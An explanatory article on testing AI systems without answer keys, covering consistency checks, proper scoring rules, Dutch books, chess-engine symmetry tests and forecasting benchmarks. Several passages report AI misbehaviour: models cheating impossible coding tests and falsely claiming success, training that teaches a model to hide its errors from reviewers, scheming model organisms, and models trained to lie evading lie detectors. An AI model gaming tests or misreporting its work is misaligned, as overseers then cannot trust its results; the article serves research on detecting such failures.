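# Testing AI judgments without an answer key: consistency checks and forecasts that resolve later

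## Judging answers when there is no answer key

Most tests of AI systems depend on an answer key, a set of correct answers that the examiner has before scoring starts. Mathematics exams have one, as do programming tasks that come with their own tests. Some judgments have no answer key because nobody can work out the answer, the answer lies in the future, or experts disagree about what would count as right. Researchers have tried two substitutes. In a consistency check, they ask a system logically related questions and look for answers that cannot all be right. In a forecasting test, they ask about events whose outcome nobody knows yet and score the answers once the outcome is known.

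Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, requires many judgments that have no answer key. The model that worries researchers is often too dangerous to test freely, or does not exist yet, so they experiment on a weaker model and then judge how much they can infer about the stronger one from the result. Sometimes the weaker model is a "model organism", which researchers have deliberately trained to have some flaw so that they can study it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example of such a judgment: how relevant is an experiment on a given model organism to whether the next generation of AI agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective? An AI research assistant could give a fluent answer with a percentage today, but nobody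 could check whether it was right.

Even in easier cases, results on weak models can mislead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak model's guidance. On a pair of small models, they came close to a perfect score. Anthropic then tried one of their best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and found no statistically significant improvement. The team suspects its single attempt was flawed, so the method may still work. This case was easier because the team could test the method on a stronger model: Sonnet 4 already existed, the trial was safe, and there was a score to compare.

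### Three ways to lack a key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as a case where an answer exists but no person can check it. Every position has a true value under perfect play, but when an engine far stronger than any human estimates that value, no human can tell whether the estimate is right. Waiting for the game to end helps little, because the result is only one piece of evidence about dozens of separate evaluations, and the true value of the position at move 20 is no easier to see afterward. A consistency check still works, because anyone can see that swapping the two players' positions, with everything else equal, should not change the evaluation.

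Forecasts are different because their answers eventually become known. A tester can therefore use both substitutes for an answer key. With forecasts of next year's election, for example, the tester can look for contradictions among them now and score them against the result later.

No agreed fact settles whether a bail decision was right. People disagree about how to weigh fairness against risk, and a court that jails a suspect does not learn whether that suspect would have offended again if free. Waiting gives the tester nothing to score in such a case. A consistency check can still help if people who disagree about the decision agree about a rule, for instance that adding a felony to a defendant's record should not improve the chance of bail. But the inference is weaker than in chess. Fluri and colleagues' framework assumes that a true answer exists and is merely unknown. Where there is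 no true answer, a contradiction shows that the system broke a shared rule, but it is harder to say that one of its answers was false.

The model-organism question combines these cases. Time might reveal whether the next agent schemes, but experts may never agree on how much one experiment should count as evidence. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a particular problem with waiting for the answer, which is that the most direct feedback is often the least safe. A bad idea for making models more capable eventually produces a disappointing benchmark score, but the equally direct test of an alignment idea is to deploy the powerful system and see whether a catastrophe follows.

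### Why experiments keep to short tasks with known answers

Most alignment experiments nevertheless study tasks that have an answer key, because researchers comparing training methods need to score each one and get many scores quickly. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI is easiest to train on tasks where everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and where checking one takes seconds and involves little noise.

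Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem of this kind for its automated researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the details. A teacher model with half a billion parameters supplied labels to a student with four billion. Every item was a two-way choice with a known answer, such as whether a piece of code was correct, and each training run took under two hours. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

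$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by the teacher} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student taught with true answers} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of items right, a student trained on true answers gets 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 75%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The PGR can't be calculated without the true answers, because all three scores are measured against them.

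Research on human oversight also relies on an answer key, though less obviously. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a non-expert supervises a model that is better at the task than they are, and an expert's judgment serves as the answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) treats the expert's evaluation as an approximate upper limit and measures how close the non-expert gets to it. In an early test that *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone. Because these experiments depend on the expert's judgment, they can't be run on questions that are too hard for experts as well.

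In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the cost of truth). Their best methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that results from small models can hold for larger ones, though researchers already understood these failures well enough to build benchmarks for them.

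In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Leike reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite much of a year's effort. Leike's best guess is that the tasks of this kind that have labels do not benefit from reasoning. If so, choosing tasks because they have labels may lead researchers away from the ones they most need to study.

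### Why human approval is a poor label

Bowkis and colleagues argue that for some tasks without an answer key, it is unsafe to rely on people to say whether an answer looks right. They call a task *crisp* if its success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, but people can still be good at judging it. Few people could write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, for example, but they recognise one easily. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which people's judgement is also "systematically flawed". Their historical example is the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would have approved a paper that assumed it existed.

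Adding more reviewers would average out random mistakes, but not systematic ones. Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. After review, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. The papers have improved, but nine in ten of the remaining errors are the kind these reviewers usually miss. A second round by similar reviewers would catch about 9 of the remaining 50 errors, compared with 50 of 100 in the first round.

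Training a model on reviewers' approval adds to the problem, because an error that nobody notices earns as much reward as a correct result. Only the errors that reviewers spot lose reward, so over many rounds training removes those and leaves the rest, or teaches the model to make its errors harder to spot.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make undetected mistakes, but they expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because these may not look like human ones. For example, an AI agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models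 will fake success under pressure, but evaluators caught those cases, so the figures don't measure how often a fake goes undetected. The case against using approval as a label therefore depends mostly on the reasoning, which seems sound wherever reviewers share a blind spot.

Collecting more AI-written evidence may not help either. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is about 10%.

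Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. Carlsmith agrees that people judge poorly where they must rely on "just thinking about it", as in philosophy or futurism, but thinks much alignment work resembles ordinary experimental science. AI systems could do much of that work, in Carlsmith's view, and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Both substitutes for an answer key described below are candidates for such methods.

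### Scoring a probability

Each substitute for an answer key works best when the system states probabilities. A forecast for a yes-or-no event is then a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$ over all the questions, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

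The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in 1950 and, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Take a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and wonders what number $p$ to announce. The expected score is

$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = (p-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

The squared term is zero when $p = 0.7$ and positive everywhere else, so honesty gives the best expected score, 0.21. That remainder is uncertainty about the event itself, and no choice of $p$ removes it. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome looks just as natural, but it rewards exaggeration:

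| Announced probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than their real belief, and *strictly proper* if reporting anything else makes their expected score worse. Such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of $-\log$ of the probability assigned to what happened. The two scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even on unlimited data, because they penalize mistakes differently. Giving 0%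 to an event that then happens brings a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

Forecasters can also be judged on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. This is easy to achieve without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A second forecaster says 90% on 50 mornings and 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 45 days in the first group and 5 in the second. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09.

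### Coherence and the Dutch book

Coherence can be checked without knowing outcomes, unlike Brier scores and calibration. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their separate probabilities.

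A bet is the classic way to show what goes wrong when a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent. In this bet, each stated probability is the price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, so 60% means 60 cents. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite will buy both tickets for 120 cents, but exactly one will pay, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever happens.

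| Outcome | Ticket on the event | Ticket on the opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | gains 40 cents | loses 60 cents | loses 20 cents |
| Event does not happen | loses 60 cents | gains 40 cents | loses 20 cents |

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, made at the forecaster's own prices, on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. If the forecaster had said 40% and 40%, a bookmaker would buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect a dollar, so the forecaster would again lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti and gives the general theorem that whenever prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. With some restrictions on the bets, the converse also holds, so prices that follow the rules allow no Dutch book.

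A tester can compute the guaranteed loss from betting at inconsistent probabilities before any outcome is known, because the loss depends only on the stated numbers. Nobody has to place the bets, so it doesn't matter that a forecaster can refuse to gamble or that a bookmaker could take the other side and give the forecaster a sure gain. How much the loss reveals about accuracy is a separate question, since someone who gives 99% to a falsehood and 1% to the truth is still consistent.

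### How the two substitutes work

In a consistency check, a tester asks a model related questions and checks whether its answers fit a rule that the true answers must follow. Fluri and colleagues give the general form of such a rule: if the questions stand in some relation $P$, the true answers must stand in some relation $Q$. For example, Argentina must get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so getting through must be at least as probable as winning. A model that says 50% for winning and 40% for getting through has made at least one mistake, though the check does not show which number is wrong. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will find fewer errors that way. A model that gives different replies to the same question can also contradict itself by chance, and averaging several replies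 reduces this.

A forecasting test uses questions that each have a deadline and a stated rule for resolution, which means deciding the answer once the outcome is known. In a live forecast, the forecaster records a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. After the question resolves, the tester scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule. One question is weak evidence, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so the tester needs many questions and enough time for them to resolve. A backtest avoids the wait by asking about events that have already happened but fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data supposedly contains nothing. The tester then has to guard against leakage, which is when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster by any route.

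## A chess engine, a forecaster and a bail adviser tested for contradictions

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks in three fields where nobody could mark the answers: chess positions rated by superhuman engines, forecasts of distant events, and legal decisions. They wrote every check in the same form. Let $f$ be the system under test and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ a set of related questions. The system is consistent with a rule $(P, Q)$ if, for all questions,

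$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

As before, $P$ is a relation between the questions and $Q$ is a relation between the answers, and a person must be able to verify both. The true answers must satisfy $Q$, so if the system's answers violate it, at least one of them is false, but the violation doesn't show which one or how many.

A single counterexample proves that a system is inconsistent, but for most rules it is infeasible to prove that a system is consistent on every possible input. Passing the checks is also weak evidence of accuracy. For example, a chess engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all the chess checks described below.

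The argument assumes that a model's answer doesn't affect what is true, but some forecasts can change the outcome they predict. Suppose depositors read a model's forecast of whether their bank will fail. A forecast of 90% might start a run on the bank, while a forecast of 5% might keep everyone calm. If two copies of the model gave these forecasts, they would contradict each other, yet each could be accurate if it were the one published. Fluri and colleagues say their framework doesn't currently handle such cases.

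### The method's origin in software testing

Programmers faced the problem of the missing answer key long before AI researchers did. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) discuss a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can confirm by hand that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare the two distances. They called this metamorphic testing because each new test is derived from an earlier one.

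Such a test catches only bugs that affect the two runs differently. Suppose the true distance is 34 and a bug adds 10 to every result. The program then reports 44 in both directions and passes. Chen and colleagues also suggest splitting the route in two and checking that the parts add up to the whole. If the true parts are 20 and 14, the buggy program reports 30 and 24, which add up to 54, not 44. The errors a consistency check exposes therefore depend on which rules the tester thought of.

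*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to machine learning in a general form. One of its rules is that if a bank's model denies someone a loan, it should still deny it when that person's income falls. The paper also has twelve rules for models that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. One is that more felonies should not lower the predicted risk. A neural network broke seven of the twelve and a decision tree broke six. Fluri and colleagues applied the method to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to obtain.

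Software testers call a method *sound* if every failure it reports is a real bug, and *complete* if it finds every bug. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness by relying mainly on rules without exceptions, and so gave up many less conclusive signs of error that an expert might notice.

### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that evaluates a position by exploring possible continuations. Each step of this search is a "node", and Fluri and colleagues allowed 400 nodes per position by default. The engine outputs the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a certain win.

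The researchers checked the engine's evaluation of a position, not its choice of move. In a forum post about the work, they explain that moves are poorly suited to consistency checks. Two engines with radically different evaluations of a position can easily pick the same move, and a tiny change in evaluation can make an engine switch between two equally good ones. The engine chooses its move based on the evaluation, which can take many values, so contradictions are easier to see and measure there. The researchers suggest doing the same for other tasks by finding a variable that governs the decision, asking the model for it, and checking it across different settings.

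The four rules need only a beginner's knowledge of chess:

- If a player has just one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should stay the same.
- A chessboard has a direction only because pawns move one way and kings can castle. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- If White and Black exchange their setups and everything else is adjusted to match, the evaluation should stay the same for the player in the same situation.
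- The engine's evaluation already assumes the best play, so playing the move it recommends should leave the evaluation roughly where it was.

Three of the checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 artificial ones for the rotation and reflection checks. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than the stated amount.

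| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Exchanged setups | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Gaps that large are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. The top row is not quite comparable with the others because it records the largest gap across seven transformations of each board. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

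### More search, and searching for failures

A longer search makes the engine more consistent, but failures fall more slowly than the search grows. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. For gaps above 0.05, the failure rate fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. Each doubling of the search removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures.

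A comparison of two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine, suggests that consistency depends more on search than on the quality of the evaluation. One version evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with an older, hand-written formula. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes to match Leela's playing strength, and the older version needed about 4.1 million. At equal strength, the older version was more consistent, with gaps above 0.25 in 1.2% to 1.7% of positions, compared with 2.8% to 5.1% for the neural one. When the team cut the older version to 81,000 nodes, it was no longer more consistent.

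Random sampling becomes inefficient if failures become rare, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by the gap between the engine's evaluations of that board and of the same board rotated by 180 degrees. The algorithm then took the boards with the largest gaps, swapped pieces between them, and made small random changes, such as moving a piece to another square. It repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting again.

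At 1,600 nodes, the search algorithm's first run found gaps above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, nine times the 0.01% found by random sampling. Each method examined 50,000 positions, so the counts were roughly 45 and 5, too few to make the exact ratio reliable. Two further runs found such gaps in 0.2% and 0.08% of positions. The algorithm found fewer gaps above 0.05 than random sampling did (8.9% against 15.0%), but it was searching for severe failures. A low failure rate on random inputs therefore doesn't rule out a much higher rate in a targeted search.

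### Was the engine superhuman, and were these faults?

A chess player who read the forum post objected that the engine, Leela, was not superhuman at these settings. The reader argued that Leela's evaluations only become precise with enough search, and that a few hundred nodes might leave it somewhere between a strong amateur and a grandmaster. On the reader's own computer, Leela solved one of the published failures after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. One of the researchers replied with outside estimates of a 2021 version's rating, about 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, both above any human player. People who work on Leela thought newer versions were probably superhuman even at 20 nodes. The reader then agreed that the engine was almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of nodes.

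A few more seconds of search can also remove a contradiction. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues tested this on Stockfish in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), after an earlier team had reported many violations of similar rules. They reproduced those violations at the original search depth of ten half-moves, but most vanished at a depth of twenty on positions from real games. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, they always found a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped. On the earlier team's full set, which included random positions and puzzles, deeper search did not help in the same way, and violations of the exchanged-setup rule became more common.

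Martin and colleagues also traced the cause. An engine considers legal moves in some order, and reflecting the board changes that order. In a shallow search, the order affects which lines the engine explores. When they forced the same order on both boards at depth ten, more than 95% of the gaps on random positions disappeared. They concluded that the behavior is "not a bug, but a feature" of how engines search, and that fixing it would take extra computing time without making Stockfish play better.

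The logic of the checks still holds, because if an engine gives two different numbers for equivalent positions, at least one is wrong, whatever the reason. But Martin and colleagues show that a proven error may not be worth fixing, since the engine's designers want it to win games and never promised exact values from a shallow search. Their results, however, concern Stockfish, and three of the four checks on Leela used positions from real games.

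Language models do far worse than engines on the same symmetries. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. They counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within three pawns of each other, a generous margin. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. Many failures occurred before the models evaluated the position at all. The models declined to score 1,367 rotated positions, and in 818 of these replies they misread the text describing the board and wrongly reported that one side had more than one king. Five of the six models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures probably understate what such models can do.

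### Forecasts from two 2023 models

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Both are far weaker than current models, so the failure rates are of mostly historical interest, but the design of the checks has lasted. The team asked each question several times and took the median reply. They used four rules, each with a violation score from 0 to 1:

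- Negation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. The score is the distance of the sum from 1.
- Paraphrase: four wordings of one question must get the same probability. The score is the largest difference between them.
- Monotonicity: some quantities can only move one way. The men's 100-metre record cannot be slower in 2040 than in 2025. The score is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ measures how well the order of the forecasts matches the required order, from −1 to 1.
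- Bayes' rule: for any two events, $\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$, because both sides are the probability that $A$ and $B$ both happen. The score is the square root of the gap between the two sides.

The team called a violation strong if its score was above 0.2.

| Rule | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
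| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent on the three simpler rules but hardly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues think this hints that complex checks may still expose failures after models learn to pass simple ones.

The rates in a column can't be compared across rules, though, because 0.2 means something different for each rule. Under negation, a strong violation requires two probabilities that add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Under monotonicity, swapping the forecasts for two neighboring years scores only 0.05, so a strong violation requires a sequence that is badly out of order. Bayes' rule is stricter. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and, if it does, a 60% chance of also winning the popular vote. The chance of both is then 30%.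 If the model also gives the party a 40% chance of winning the popular vote and, in that case, a 90% chance of winning the presidency, the chance of both is 36%. The gap is 0.06 and its square root is about 0.24, which counts as a strong violation even though the forecasts look fairly reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that choosing equivalent thresholds is an unsolved design problem. A later benchmark addresses it with an arbitrage metric, which puts different rules on one scale by computing the profit a trader could guarantee.

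Some of the contradictions come from randomness in the model's answers. To find out how many, the team repeated the paraphrase test on GPT-3.5-turbo, but asked each question four times in the same words instead of in four different wordings. Strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%, so randomness accounts for less than a fifth of them.

Some of the remaining violations may come from flaws in the questions. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded faulty ones by hand, but one of their published examples treats "at least 100 deaths" and "no less than 100 casualties" as the same event. Casualties can include the wounded, so a careful forecaster would be right to give the second a higher probability. Other violations came from misreading the questions. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes missed the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the negated question and then reported the probability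 of the original event. Such a contradiction is real, but we can learn little from it about the model's underlying forecast.

Fluri and colleagues also tried prompting the models to be consistent. When they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and consider both, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to about five sets of questions, so both may be noise. Still, there was no sign that following one rule better made the model more coherent in general. If the same is true of training, a developer could train a model to pass the known checks without fixing the errors the checks were meant to reveal.

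### Bail and human rights

The bail test used criminal records from Florida's COMPAS data, which the news organization ProPublica had collected to study bias in a risk-scoring system. For each of 1,560 suspects, Fluri and colleagues made ten altered copies, some with a worse record and some with a better one, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. The model could answer yes, no or undecided. With randomness set to its minimum, its answers moved in the wrong direction for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most of these cases included an "undecided" answer. The model switched from denying bail to granting it for only three suspects when their record was made worse, and from granting it to denying it for seven when their record was made better.

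The team asked about bail rather than the risk of reoffending because it's possible, though unlikely, that beyond some point one more past crime goes with a lower risk. A model that predicted this would then be right. But granting bail *because* a suspect has committed more crimes is unfair whatever the statistics show, so the rule is a moral one.

Fluri and colleagues think the violation rate was low because each record contained only a few facts, which lets a model follow a simple rule. The coarse answers may also have hidden some inconsistency, since a model can move closer to granting bail without its answer changing from no to yes. A simple rule can also be consistent but bad, since a model that denied bail to everyone would get a perfect consistency score. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical example in which, across the models it compares, those with higher self-consistency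 tended to be more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes.

In a second legal test, looking inside the model helped the team find more contradictions. They trained a small language model to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, then reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only if it had been close to 50%. When they used the model's internal attention weights to pick the fact that most influenced the prediction, the rewording flipped half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions. The genetic algorithm used on the chess engine needed only the engine's outputs. Access to a model's internals can make the search even more efficient, but outside testers often don't have it.

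### Could contradictions reveal lying?

Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks will one day help detect dishonest models. They think GPT-4's contradictions almost certainly came from mistaken beliefs and poor reasoning rather than lying. But they expect such mistakes to become rarer as models improve, which they argue will make the remaining contradictions a better sign of lying. Their experiments don't test this conjecture.

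Bayes' rule shows what it depends on. After seeing a contradiction, a tester should update as follows:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{lying} \mid \text{contradiction})}{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid \text{contradiction})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{lying})}{\Pr(\text{honest})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{lying})}{\Pr(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose a weak model contradicts itself on 40% of question sets when honest and 50% when lying. A contradiction is then only 1.25 times as likely when the model is lying, so it is almost no evidence of a lie. If a stronger model contradicts itself on 1% of sets when honest and 20% when lying, the ratio is 20, and a contradiction is strong evidence of a lie. But if the stronger model has also become good at staying consistent when it lies, and contradicts itself on 1% of sets either way, the ratio is 1 and the check can't help detect lies.

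The conjecture holds only if lies remain harder to keep consistent than the truth, even for very capable models. Fluri and colleagues assume this, and it is somewhat plausible, because a liar has to track both what is true and what it has said. But a model that can reason well about the world can presumably also reason well about a false version of it, especially if its training has rewarded it for passing consistency checks.

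The closest evidence comes from other kinds of lie detector. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates four of them on 31 models whose weights are public. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, which is consistent with the conjecture. On models that researchers had trained to say the opposite of what they believed, every detector that relied on the model's internal activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. The study didn't test for contradictions between answers, but it suggests that success against models told to lie may not carry over to models trained to lie.

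## A forecasting benchmark scored by guaranteed betting profit

Fluri and colleagues couldn't compare a model's failures on different rules, because each rule had its own scoring formula. Two of the three researchers then joined a larger team to build a benchmark with a common scale. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) treat a model's probabilities as prices and score each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those prices. They chose questions that had already resolved, but only after the models' training data ended, so they could also calculate Brier scores and test whether forecasters that contradict themselves less predict better.

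### From a question to a score

The benchmark has five steps:

1. The team collected base questions with known outcomes. They took 242 from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024. Questions based on news reports tend to have the answer "yes", because they describe things that happened, so a language model swapped names and other details to create similar questions that might resolve to "no".
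2. GPT-4o wrote logically related questions. For example, it combined a question about a US law on AI in energy management with one about a Canadian AI policy, and asked whether both would happen before 2028. To avoid absurd pairings, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the team kept the best 200 for each check.
3. Another model call verified the logic, for instance that the resolution rules for "not A" really were the opposite of those for A, and rejected faulty sets.
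4. The team put each question to the forecaster separately.
5. They scored each set of answers for consistency, using two metrics.

The forecasters were built on eight models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models. Some had to give a number immediately, while others had to reason first. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions for each of ten checks. The team also wrote questions that resolve by 2028, and forecasts on those have no Brier scores yet.

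The fourth step matters a lot. When Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related stock-market events in a single request, the contradictions almost disappeared. Their standard test uses separate requests because different users of a deployed model ask different questions, in sessions that share nothing.

### The ten checks

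Here $f(A)$ is the probability that the forecaster gives to event $A$. The examples all use one coherent set of forecasts about a football match. The chance of rain is 30%, and the chance of cancellation is 50% if it rains and 10% if it stays dry, so the overall chance of cancellation is 22%.

| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $f(A) + f(\text{not } A) = 1$ | Rain is 30%, so no rain must be 70%. |
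| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one event get the same probability | "Will it rain?" and "Will there be rain?" must both get 30%. |
| Consequence | If $A$ implies $B$, then $f(A) \le f(B)$ | Rain on Saturday can't be likelier than rain at the weekend. |
| And-or | $f(A) + f(B) = f(A \text{ and } B) + f(A \text{ or } B)$ | Rain and cancellation add up to 52%, so "both" (15%) and "at least one" (37%) must too. |
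| And | $f(A \text{ and } B)$ is at most the smaller of $f(A)$ and $f(B)$, and at least $f(A) + f(B) - 1$ | "Rain and cancellation" can be at most 22%. |
| Or | $f(A \text{ or } B)$ is at least the larger of $f(A)$ and $f(B)$, and at most their sum | "Rain or cancellation" must be between 30% and 52%. |
| But | $f(A \text{ or } B) = f(A) + f(B \text{ but not } A)$ | Rain (30%) plus a dry cancellation (7%) must equal "rain or cancellation" (37%). |
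| Conditional | $f(A) \times f(B \text{ given } A) = f(A \text{ and } B)$ | 30% × 50% must equal the chance of both, 15%. |
| Double conditional | The same with a third event $C$ | If 80% of rained-off matches bring a refund, all three together must be 15% × 80% = 12%. |
| Expected evidence | $f(B)$ is the average of $f(B \text{ given } A)$ and $f(B \text{ given not } A)$, weighted by the chances of $A$ and not $A$ | 50% × 30% + 10% × 70% must equal the chance of cancellation, 22%. |

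### The arbitrage metric

In the Dutch book described earlier, a forecaster who gave 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite lost 20 cents on each pair of tickets. At fixed prices, though, a trader could repeat the bet forever, so even a tiny inconsistency would bring an unlimited loss. Paleka and colleagues avoid this with a logarithmic market maker, an imaginary dealer that opens at the forecaster's prices and moves them against the trader as the trader buys or sells. A trader who moves an event's price from $f$ to $p$ earns the following once the event resolves:

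$$\ln p - \ln f \ \text{ if it happens}, \qquad \ln(1-p) - \ln(1-f) \ \text{ if it does not}$$

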